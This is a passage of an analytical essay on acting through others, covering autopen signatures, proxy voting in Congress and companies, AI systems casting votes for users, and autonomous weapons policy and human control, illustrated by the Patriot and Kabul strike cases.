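In *Combe's Case* (1614), English judges held that someone with a power of attorney must act in the name of the person who gave it, since that person "appoints the attorney to be in his place". In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that the owner of a bill of exchange could authorize someone else to sign for him, even by word of mouth, and that this was "the same as if he had done it himself". A bill of exchange was a written order to pay money, which merchants passed on by signing it. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president, cites both cases in its opinion *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005).

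In 1726 a court held a lease void because the agent had not made it in the name of the house's owner. Some courts applied this rule even when the owner had plainly meant to be bound, though others required the owner's name only for deeds and similar formal documents. An owner could therefore authorise someone to let a house and still not have let it. This fits Ludwig's view that a proxy's signature works only because people accept the arrangement.

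The 1701 rule applied even if the owner had not chosen the tenant. Agents usually signed as part of business they were conducting for someone else, and the law let them conduct almost any business. An agent could choose the tenant, settle the rent and then write the owner's name. The rule therefore establishes whose signature it is, but not how much of the decision the signer made.

### The president's autopen

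An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a stored signature. In 2005 the White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether a president could use one to sign a bill. The Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill "he shall sign it", which makes approving and signing two steps. The Office concluded that a president may direct a subordinate to affix the signature, but stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision to approve. It added that the machine would be useful when the president is away from Washington and a bill has to take effect at once to prevent a government shutdown. In May 2011 Barack Obama, who was in France, had an autopen sign a bill extending surveillance powers that were about to expire.

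The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. Its argument about signing seems strong, since the machine adds nothing to the bill. But a handwritten signature is also evidence that the president had the page in front of him. An autopen signature shows only that somebody had access to the machine, so checking whether the president made the decision means relying on emails, minutes and people's memories.

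The use of autopens became a political dispute over Joe Biden, whose staff used one for many of the pardons and shortened sentences he granted near the end of his term. In March 2025 Donald Trump declared some of the pardons void and alleged that Biden had known nothing about them. Biden told the *New York Times* that July that he had made every decision. The paper reported that he had approved the standards for choosing large groups of prisoners, but not each name. Prison officials then supplied further information, and his aides ran the final list through the autopen without asking him to approve it again. In October Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued that actions were invalid if no record showed Biden's own approval, but the committee's Democrats rejected this. In November Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden's autopen had signed. At the end of 2025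 no court had ruled on the pardons, and one may never have to unless prosecutors charge somebody Biden pardoned.

What matters is whether Biden made the decision, and his use of an autopen is close to irrelevant. In 2024 a federal appeals court said that the Constitution does not require a president to put a pardon in writing. A president can also decide by approving standards. In 1977 Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a class, without a list of names. An official who checks whether someone belongs to such a class carries out the president's decision. If Biden's standards were clear enough to apply in this way, the shortened sentences were his acts. If his aides had to judge which prisoners deserved mercy, they made part of the decision, and the argument for the autopen does not extend to that part.

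### How much a proxy may decide

A proxy who votes on someone's behalf may have no discretion, some, or as much as the voter would have had. The proxy card that American companies send their shareholders often includes all three. Few shareholders attend the annual meeting, so the card authorises people named by the company to vote their shares. If a shareholder ticks "against", the proxy must vote against. If the shareholder signs the card but leaves a box blank, the proxy votes as the card specifies, usually as the board recommends. The proxy can generally use their own judgement on business that the company learned of too late to print on the card.

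Large investors often give proxies discretion within limits. A pension fund might tell its asset manager to vote against any director who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings, and otherwise to vote in the fund's interest. The fund has decided to oppose all such absentee directors, although it may never have heard of a particular director its manager votes against.

Exact instructions lose much of their value if nobody can check whether the proxy followed them. A British voter can appoint a proxy for a parliamentary election and tell the proxy which candidate to vote for. But the ballot is secret, so the proxy can in practice vote for anyone, and the voter will probably never find out.

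The power to revoke a proxy also depends on timing. The British voter can still vote in person at the polling station, provided the proxy has not already voted. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a proxy's vote at a company meeting stands unless the company is notified of the revocation by a deadline, which can be no later than the start of the meeting. A shareholder who changes their mind on the morning of the meeting may therefore count as having voted for a merger they now oppose. Like the rule on apparent authority, this protects people who can rely only on what they have been told.

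Some proxies are irrevocable. A lender who takes shares as security for a loan may insist on the right to vote them until the borrower repays, and may vote them in ways the borrower dislikes. The borrower still owns the shares and agreed to the arrangement, but it would be odd to describe the lender's votes as the borrower's decisions.

### Voting for absent members of Congress

In May 2020 the US House of Representatives allowed members who stayed away during the pandemic to vote by proxy through a colleague, who had no discretion. Courthouse News reports that absent members had to give written instructions for each bill, and new ones if the bill changed or the House added a vote. They could withdraw the proxy by letter, and voting in person withdrew it automatically.

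This may be the strongest case for saying that a vote cast by somebody else was the absent member's own. The member chose yes or no on a particular text shortly before the vote. According to a brief that four members filed in court, some members even changed their votes through their proxies during the voting. The authorship of the votes would have been the same if a machine had read out the instructions instead of a colleague.

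The legal challenge to proxy voting concerned physical attendance. In December 2022 the House passed a spending bill worth about $1.7 trillion by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Of the 427 members who took part, 226 did so by proxy, so only 201 were there, fewer than the 218 needed for a majority of the full House. Representative Chip Roy asked how there could be a quorum, the minimum attendance for doing business, and the presiding member replied that proxies counted under the House's rules.

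In 2023, Texas sued to stop the federal government from enforcing the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act against the state. That part of the bill requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnant workers. The Constitution says that a majority of each chamber "shall constitute a Quorum to do Business", and a district judge agreed with Texas that this meant a majority physically present.

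In August 2025 two of three appeal judges reversed that decision. Graves (2025) wrote for the majority in *Texas v. Bondi* that the clause does not mention physical presence. The clause lets a minority of members compel absent ones to attend, which seems to assume a physical meeting, but he saw no reason why a House meeting online could not compel members to log on. He also thought the clause existed to stop a minority from making law, whereas over 99% of the House had taken part in this vote.

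Graves's historical argument concerned *unanimous consent*, a procedure by which a chamber adopts a measure if nobody present objects. The Senate has used it since 1789, often with hardly anyone in the room. By his count, senators have confirmed 69 Supreme Court justices this way. He argued that if the Constitution required a majority to be physically present, the senators of 1789 who had helped write it would presumably have complained.

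Judge Cory Wilson dissented from Graves's opinion. Dictionaries of the time defined "absent" as either not being there or not paying attention, and he thought a clause about when Congress may legislate obviously used the first meaning. He added that presence by proxy would fail even under the second meaning, because a colleague's announcement does not show that the absent member is paying attention. The member could have sent instructions in the morning and been asleep during the vote.

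Both judges relied on *United States v Ballin* (1892), which concerned a tariff bill on which only 141 members had voted. The Speaker also counted dozens of members who were in the chamber but refused to vote, and the Supreme Court held that they counted towards a quorum. The Court required "the presence of a majority" and let the House choose any reasonably reliable method of establishing it. Graves treated the proxy rule as one such method. Wilson replied that the House's power to choose a counting method does not let it decide what being present means.

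The case then went to all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reports that their January 2026 order vacated the panel's ruling. The Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House’s pandemic-era proxy voting policy* (2026) describes the May hearing, where Trump's Justice Department defended a rule that House Democrats had introduced and Republicans had since dropped.

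Texas won by nine votes to eight on 20 November 2026, in a case renamed *Texas v. Blanche* after the attorney general changed. Wilson (2026), now writing for the majority, held that "'Proxy presence' does not count." The government had also argued that courts must accept a bill as validly passed once the officers of both chambers have signed it. Wilson rejected this argument, as Graves had in 2025, because nobody disputed how many members had been in the room.

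Graves wrote the main dissent, for himself and six colleagues. He again relied on unanimous consent (Henderson, 2026, *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote*). He also criticized the remedy. The majority's reasoning applied to the whole bill, but the order only prevents the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy provision against Texas. Graves said the majority did not explain why its ruling should affect only "one small sliver" of the law (Raymond, 2026, *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules*). Judge Catharina Haynes dissented separately in a footnote because she thought it inappropriate for the court to override the House on this matter.

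Wilson seems to have the better reading of the word "absent". The history of unanimous consent helps Graves less than it first appears, because a chamber that proceeds this way presumes a quorum until a member questions it. That history shows that Congress has long tolerated thin attendance when nobody complains, but not that the missing members count as present, which is what Roy was told they do when he asked. But Graves has a good point about the clause's purpose, because the absent members had given exact instructions, so their absence gave the people in the room no extra power.

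The court did not deny that the 226 votes were the absent members' own. In *Ballin*, members who sat in the chamber and refused to vote counted towards the quorum, whereas members who voted from elsewhere in 2022 did not. Gandall, in *Proxies, Quorum, and Legislative Immunity*, notes that proxy voting need not affect the quorum. On the Fifth Circuit's view, there would be a quorum if 218 members sat in the chamber and the rest sent proxies.

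Whether the Constitution would allow the proxies' votes in that case is a separate question, as is whether members could vote remotely themselves, for instance through a secure app. The House's 2020 resolution provided for remote voting once the technology was ready, but the House had not authorised it when the spending bill passed. In his 2025 dissent Wilson wrote that the debate over such voting "is for another day". A member who pressed the button at home would be voting personally, and would be more clearly the author of the vote than someone who had sent a letter. But if a quorum requires physical presence, that member would not count towards it either.

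According to Henderson, the case could go to the Supreme Court, and the ruling could lead to challenges to other laws that the House passed while it allowed proxy voting.

### Shareholders who vote automatically

Company law is much less strict about absence, and some votes are now submitted without anyone looking at them. Asset managers hold shares in thousands of companies, many of which hold their annual meetings in the same few weeks of spring. *Proxy advisers*, firms that recommend how to vote, also run the software through which managers submit their votes. The software can fill in a manager's ballot according to the adviser's recommendations or the manager's own policy, then submit it shortly before the deadline unless somebody at the manager changes it.

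In July 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on these pre-filled and automatically submitted votes. It was particularly concerned with information that companies publish in response to a proxy adviser's recommendation. If a manager learned of such information before the deadline, and it could reasonably be expected to affect the vote, the manager was supposed to consider it before the vote went in. The SEC also asked managers to consider how much to tell their clients about automated voting.

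This comes close to a legal duty to reconsider a plan. The software can carry out a decision made in March, but the manager has to reconsider it if something important turns up in April. The buyer with the $900 rule has no such duty, and the seller will ship the second laptop. The manager's duty still had a weakness, because a manager who never looked for new information would be less likely to learn of any.

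The SEC withdrew the guidance in 2022, when it also loosened its rules on proxy advisers. Managers still have a general duty to vote in their clients' best interests, and they would struggle to defend ignoring news that obviously mattered. But the SEC no longer explains how that duty applies to a ballot that software has already filled in.

Individuals own nearly 40% of ExxonMobil's shares, but the company told the SEC that only about a quarter of them vote. In September 2025 it announced a programme that lets them give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. The instruction can cover every item, or exclude contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. Shareholders receive a reminder each year, can withdraw at any time, and can override the instruction by voting on a particular item themselves.

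Federal rules normally limit a proxy to the next annual meeting, but ExxonMobil's programme lets shareholders have their shares always voted with the board. The SEC's staff told the company in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement action against the programme, though such a letter doesn't bind a court. In October 2025 a pension fund for police officers in Hollywood, Florida, sued ExxonMobil over the programme. Critics objected mainly that shareholders cannot choose to have their shares always voted against the board, or according to an environmental group's recommendations.

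ExxonMobil's defenders can say that large investors have long used standing policies, and that someone who trusts the board should not have to fill in a form each year to show it. They are partly right, because when a person adopts a policy of following someone else's advice, following it is partly their own doing. But an instruction to "vote against directors who miss a quarter of the meetings" ties the votes to facts, while "vote as the board recommends" lets whoever is on the board next year decide them, including on the board's own pay and re-election.

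The reminder and the power to override therefore matter a great deal. A shareholder who reads the list of proposals each spring and leaves the instruction in place is in much the same position as Frankfurt's coasting driver, while one who signed up three years ago and deletes the reminder emails has decided little beyond trusting the board. The company counts both votes the same way, so it cannot tell from the total how many shareholders considered a proposal and how many forgot that they had joined.

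### Votes cast by AI systems

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for its American votes and rely partly on its own AI system, Proxy IQ. The system was to analyse information from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. Formally, the managers still decide. But if each meeting has ten items, there are 30,000 votes, and a team of ten people working full time for three months would have less than ten minutes for each. That may be enough time to consider reappointing an auditor, but not a disputed merger. In practice, the system's recommendations will determine many routine votes, as the proxy advisers' recommendations did.

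Members of online groups called *decentralised autonomous organisations* hold digital tokens and use them to vote on matters such as how to spend a shared fund. Turnout is often low, so members can delegate their votes to another person or a program. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, said it was developing AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly.

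A member of such a group may give no instruction about a proposal, leaving the system to predict how they would vote and then vote that way. Even a very accurate prediction is not a decision, which is why people would not accept a good opinion poll in place of an election. If the member has authorised the system, the organisation can count the vote as theirs. But like the investor who left trading decisions to a friend, the member voted through the system without intentionally supporting this proposal.

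In early 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that a personal AI model could vote for its user on most questions, but consult the user when a question was important and the model's confidence in its answer was low. Much depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, because it would not consult the user when it was confident but wrong. Showing the user every planned vote some days ahead would be safer if the user read the list, but most people probably would not do so for small matters.

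In these organisations, a member may not have a reason to revoke a delegation until it is too late to affect the current proposal. Widely used voting software records who holds each vote when voting on a proposal opens. A member who then sees their AI delegate vote for something they hate can revoke the delegation at once, but this only affects later proposals.

The House's 2020 rule required exact instructions, so it would have allowed an AI system that passed on members' instructions but excluded one that predicted their wishes. The SEC's guidance was compatible with a program that filled in every ballot, as long as somebody reconsidered a vote when important news arrived. These rules suggest that a user who wants an AI system to vote as they would needs to supervise it more afterwards if their instructions are vague. A user who wrote "no on the merger" the day before the vote can safely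 ignore the rest of the process, but one who wrote "support sensible proposals" last year needs to see the vote before it counts, with enough time to stop it.

### Valid votes and real decisions

All these rules are conventions. A pen stroke is a signature because people treat it as one, and an institution can decide that a ballot counts even if nobody read it. A valid vote is therefore poor evidence that the voter made a choice. The shareholder whose revocation arrived too late has validly voted for the merger. The absent members of Congress did choose how to vote on the spending bill, but the Fifth Circuit held that the House had not validly passed it.

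The rules are better evidence of what goes wrong when people act through others, because institutions have often written them in response to particular problems. Members must give new instructions when a bill changes so that they don't approve one text and end up voting for another. A deadline for revoking proxies lets a company announce a result without the risk of later withdrawals. These practical reasons do not all concern authorship, since a company would need some deadline even if every proxy followed its instructions perfectly.

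Some acts require a person to be present even if someone else carries them out. Under the Wills Act 1837, which still applies in England and Wales, another person can sign a will for the person making it, but only in that person's presence and by their direction. Someone with a power of attorney can sell the person's house but cannot make a will for them. A principal who dislikes a sale can complain about the agent, but a person whose will has taken effect is dead and cannot object. Parliament therefore lets someone else sign the will but requires the person to make the decision themselves, with witnesses present.

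Whether a witness counts as present can depend on how the law defines presence. During the pandemic, the British government changed the law so that witnesses to a will could be "present" by live video. The change covered wills made up to 31 January 2024. A will made and witnessed by video the next day would have been invalid, even though the witnesses would have seen just as much.

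## Military doctrine on drones and autonomous weapons

Armed forces treat a pilot who watches a target on a screen thousands of kilometres away much as they would treat a pilot in a cockpit above it. English law is stricter about presence when people witness a will, which they can no longer do by video link.

### Who does what in a drone strike

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, needs two crews. One works near the airfield and handles take-off and landing, because commands sent by satellite arrive a second or more late. The other crew may be in Nevada. Its pilot flies the aircraft and fires the missile, while a sensor operator aims the camera and holds a laser on the target to guide the missile. Intelligence analysts, often at another base, watch the same video and report what they see. A military lawyer advises on whether the strike would be lawful, but does not decide whether it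 happens.

That decision belongs to a commander with what the US military calls *target engagement authority*. When friendly troops are nearby, a controller trained to direct air strikes gives the pilot the final clearance. One clearance usually covers one attack, but US doctrine on close air support also allows "Type 3" control, in which a single clearance lets aircraft make several attacks within stated restrictions.

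Governments can move the authority to approve strikes up or down the chain of command. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a report that Donald Trump had loosened the rules for air strikes abroad. According to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*, the change reduced executive oversight and widened the range of people American forces may target. A Reaper crew might therefore fire at the same man with approval from a more junior officer than before, even though the aircraft and what the crew can see have not changed.

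In Ukraine, even a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into its target using the drone's camera, typically takes three to six people to operate, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They include an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

Military doctrine treats a remote crew like a crew in a cockpit because the laws of war put duties on the people who attack, wherever they are. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare by an expert group at Harvard applies the duty to take precautions "equally" to drones. This seems right about who has the duties. A Reaper crew is in some ways better placed to fulfil them than a crew in a cockpit, since nobody is shooting at them and they can watch a house for hours. But their camera shows a narrow patch of ground from above, and they cannot talk to anyone there.

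The crew can often still prevent the killing after the pilot has fired. If a child walks into view while the missile is in the air, the sensor operator can move the guiding laser to steer the missile into open ground. The sensor operator is one of the most junior people involved and has only seconds to do this.

The killing is most clearly the act of the commander who chose the target and the pilot who fired. The pilot is a proxy with little discretion, but can refuse an unlawful order. Garcia-Godinez's claim that a principal and a proxy can both be fully to blame fits the commander and the pilot well. The analysts mainly provide the information that the others rely on. If they mistake a farmer for a fighter, the commander kills a farmer without intending to.

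### Weapons that wait

Long before computers, navies had to consider how long a decision to use force could last. A 1907 treaty forbade them to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. It does not ban a mine that a soldier watching the path sets off by wire. Such a mine can contain the same steel and explosive, but the soldier chooses the moment and the victim.

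A mine is a script whose only condition is the pressure of a foot, whereas the $900 rule at least specifies the laptop. The "as if present" rule from the spring-gun cases doesn't help much here, because a soldier in wartime could lawfully shoot an enemy on a mined path but not a farmer, and either of them would set off the mine.

Ship-defence guns also fire by themselves, but usually with a sailor watching. The American Phalanx finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles automatically, because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can stop it. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*.

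A *loitering munition* is a drone that circles until it has a target, then destroys itself by crashing into the target. Some models send video to an operator, who picks the target. Israel's Harpy can find its own. Before launch, its crew sets a search area and the kinds of radar to look for, and the Harpy dives at a radar that matches. The crew has decided to destroy a radar of a certain kind, but does not know which one the munition will hit or who will be near it.

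### How much one decision can cover

The main rule about precautions is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Armed forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts that customary law contains similar duties.

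States have disagreed about who has these duties. Switzerland declared when it joined the treaty that they fell only on officers commanding a battalion or a larger unit, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Britain declared that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On the British reading, a crew that launches a munition it cannot recall has no duty to recall it, so a manufacturer could remove the duty by leaving out the radio. This would be perverse if planners did not also have to choose suitable weapons. Before launch, they should consider whether they may need to recall the munition.

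The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, without limiting an attack's duration or area. Article 36, a British campaign group named after another article of the same treaty, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It argues that the law requires human judgement about each attack, and that this would mean very little if a single attack could cover a whole region for a month, because the people deciding would be judging places they had never looked at. Governments that oppose new limits reply that commanders have always had to decide with incomplete information, and that existing law already forbids attacks that a commander cannot direct at a military target.

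I think time matters mainly because the facts can change. A commander who sends a Harpy over open sea for six hours can be fairly confident that there will be no apartment blocks in the area, but a market street can fill with people in ten minutes. The original decision covers the later strike only as long as the facts that justified it still roughly hold, much as the $900 rule no longer holds when the buyer already has a new laptop. A fixed limit in hours or kilometres is useful because somebody can check it, whereas a commander under pressure is likely to believe that nothing important has changed.

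### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Neither version requires a human "in the loop" to approve each strike, although many people believe the policy does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected this belief about the 2012 version, which neither contained the phrase "in the loop" nor banned autonomous weapons.

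The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself to one chosen tank is semi-autonomous. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A Harpy is therefore autonomous, because it searches for a type of radar.

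Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This partly answers the worry about decisions that last too long, because the weapon can't continue on the original decision alone once it exceeds those limits. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so this rule would allow a commander to authorize engagements over a week and across a whole province.

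Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack do not need senior review if they target objects and not people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not cover the CIA either. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision made the review procedure clearer without adding major new limits.

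All this is good evidence of how the Pentagon assigns authority, but much weaker evidence that any particular operator had real control, and outsiders have had little information to check whether they did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The directive relies on some of the same principles for responsible AI.

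The directive may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version is in force. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or curtail human judgement over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

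Suppliers had tried to set their own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then took coercive action against it. Pentagon policy required vendors to accept "any lawful use". If vendors accept this, the remaining limits are those in the law and the military's own rules, so the directive's wording matters more.

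CSIS thinks the update should change what counts as a weapon. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that software is itself an autonomous weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and assigns drones to them without further human intervention. This is persuasive, because if such software picks a building and sends a drone to it, reviewers who examine only the drone will find that it flew where it was told and will miss the choice of building. The scale of such operations is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command, a single headquarters for its scattered drone efforts, to start operating by October 2027.

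### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with firmer limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN want to ban autonomous weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of the force and those that deliberately target people. The ICRC would permit others within limits. A report by the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) lists limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and requirements for how people and the machine interact.

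The ban on unpredictable weapons needs careful drafting. A Harpy follows a simple rule, but its crew still cannot predict which radar it will hit. If that were enough for a ban, almost all autonomous weapons would be banned, leaving little for the other limits to regulate. So the ICRC must mean that some uncertainty is tolerable if the limits on place and time keep it small. An autonomous weapon used against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea could meet that standard even if its user did not know exactly which ship it would strike.

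States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2026 the ICRC judged that a draft report by the convention's expert group was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but the group adopted a much weaker version in September.

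The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

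Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a setback, whereas the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward. States have not agreed on how much human control the law should require, and any one of them can block a binding answer in this forum in 2028.

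### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what makes human control meaningful. The most influential attempt, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

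Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition to destroy an enemy radar. The officer wants to make the sky safe for friendly aircraft without killing nearby civilians. The munition responds to a radar signal. In an empty desert, this is close enough to the officer's reasons, because the officer would probably want any matching radar destroyed. If the enemy parks the radar beside a school, the officer has a strong reason to hold off, but the munition cannot respond to that reason. The same munition can therefore satisfy tracking in the desert and fail it in a town.

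Tracing depends on what the people involved know. An officer satisfies the condition if they have trained with the munition, know which civilian radars it might mistake for a military one, and accept that they will be answerable for its mistakes. But in many armed forces, the engineer would know how the munition confuses signals and the officer would know where the civilians are. If neither knows both, perhaps nobody understands what the launch is likely to do. The problem gets worse if the munition uses a trained model to recognise tanks in images, since even its engineers may be unable to say what else it will mistake for a tank.

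An obvious objection to tracking concerns whose reasons count. A munition that reliably carried out the orders of a commander bent on massacre would be highly responsive to that commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only *relevant moral* reasons count. But then a munition that aborted the attack against the commander's orders and flew back to base would track the right reasons while being plainly out of the commander's control. Tracking would then seem to measure whether the weapon behaves well.

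Others object that the conditions require too little of people. A sufficiently discerning weapon could satisfy the tracking condition while selecting every target itself for months. Supporters may see this as an advantage, since it stops armed forces from claiming that a bored soldier with a button amounts to human control. The ICRC's proposals suggest a different view, because they restrict duration and targets regardless of how discerning the weapon is. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and no one has established how much tracking is enough before a launch.

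The tracing condition also has trouble with the responsibility gap, because an officer can satisfy it while knowing only what Sparrow's commander knew, that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were explaining control and responsibility, so this objection applies only to people who would use their conditions as a test of authorship.

### A veto over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the findings of a British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because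 its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and fired, having had about one minute to decide.

Nothing physically prevented the crew from vetoing the launch, but they had no good reason to think that they should. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the software, and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The battery also lacked a direct link to its battalion headquarters, which might have known that a friendly jet was returning.

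Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had mistaken for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators were not sure the missile was real, and that an order went out to bring the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the crew could have stopped the launch but did not realise it was about to happen, and nobody decided to fire at that track, although somebody had decided to use automatic mode.

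The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that operators had been taught to trust it. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very small error rate was likely to kill somebody. Operators who had seen the system perform well in exercises full of enemy missiles would have had little reason to expect this.

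Patriot batteries defending bases would probably be exempt from senior review under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, because an operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people. The exemption makes sense when an attack leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, but those are also the conditions in which the operator would find it hardest to veto one.

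### Full control over Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. A bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans three days earlier, and the military expected another attack. It watched a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded were most likely water for his family. The strike team mistook him for a bomber, and a missile hit the car after he pulled into the courtyard of his home.

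Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had intelligence about a white Corolla, so each stop Ahmadi made looked like part of a plot. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought this was easy to miss in real time for someone who wasn't looking for it. He found no violation of the law of war, and recommended putting people in the room specifically to challenge the team's assumptions. In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would face punishment.

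People, not a machine, selected the car, watched it, estimated the risk to civilians and fired, and they had hours to change their minds. By most tests of authorship, the strike was entirely theirs. On Davidson's account, they struck the car intentionally but killed an aid worker and seven children unintentionally. Whether they had "meaningful human control" depends on what we count as the system. The Reaper and its missile did exactly what the team wanted, but the team and the drone together did not respond to the facts in the courtyard. The operation as a whole therefore arguably failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

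Kabul shows that people make terrible mistakes too, but this alone doesn't justify more autonomous weapons. A machine would not necessarily have done better, since its instructions could have included the same intelligence about a white Corolla. The Patriot crews had one minute and relied on a classification they had learned to trust, while the Kabul team had eight hours but relied on its own theory. In both cases, requiring a human decision could have saved lives only if it also changed what those people could find out.

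### Answering for subordinates

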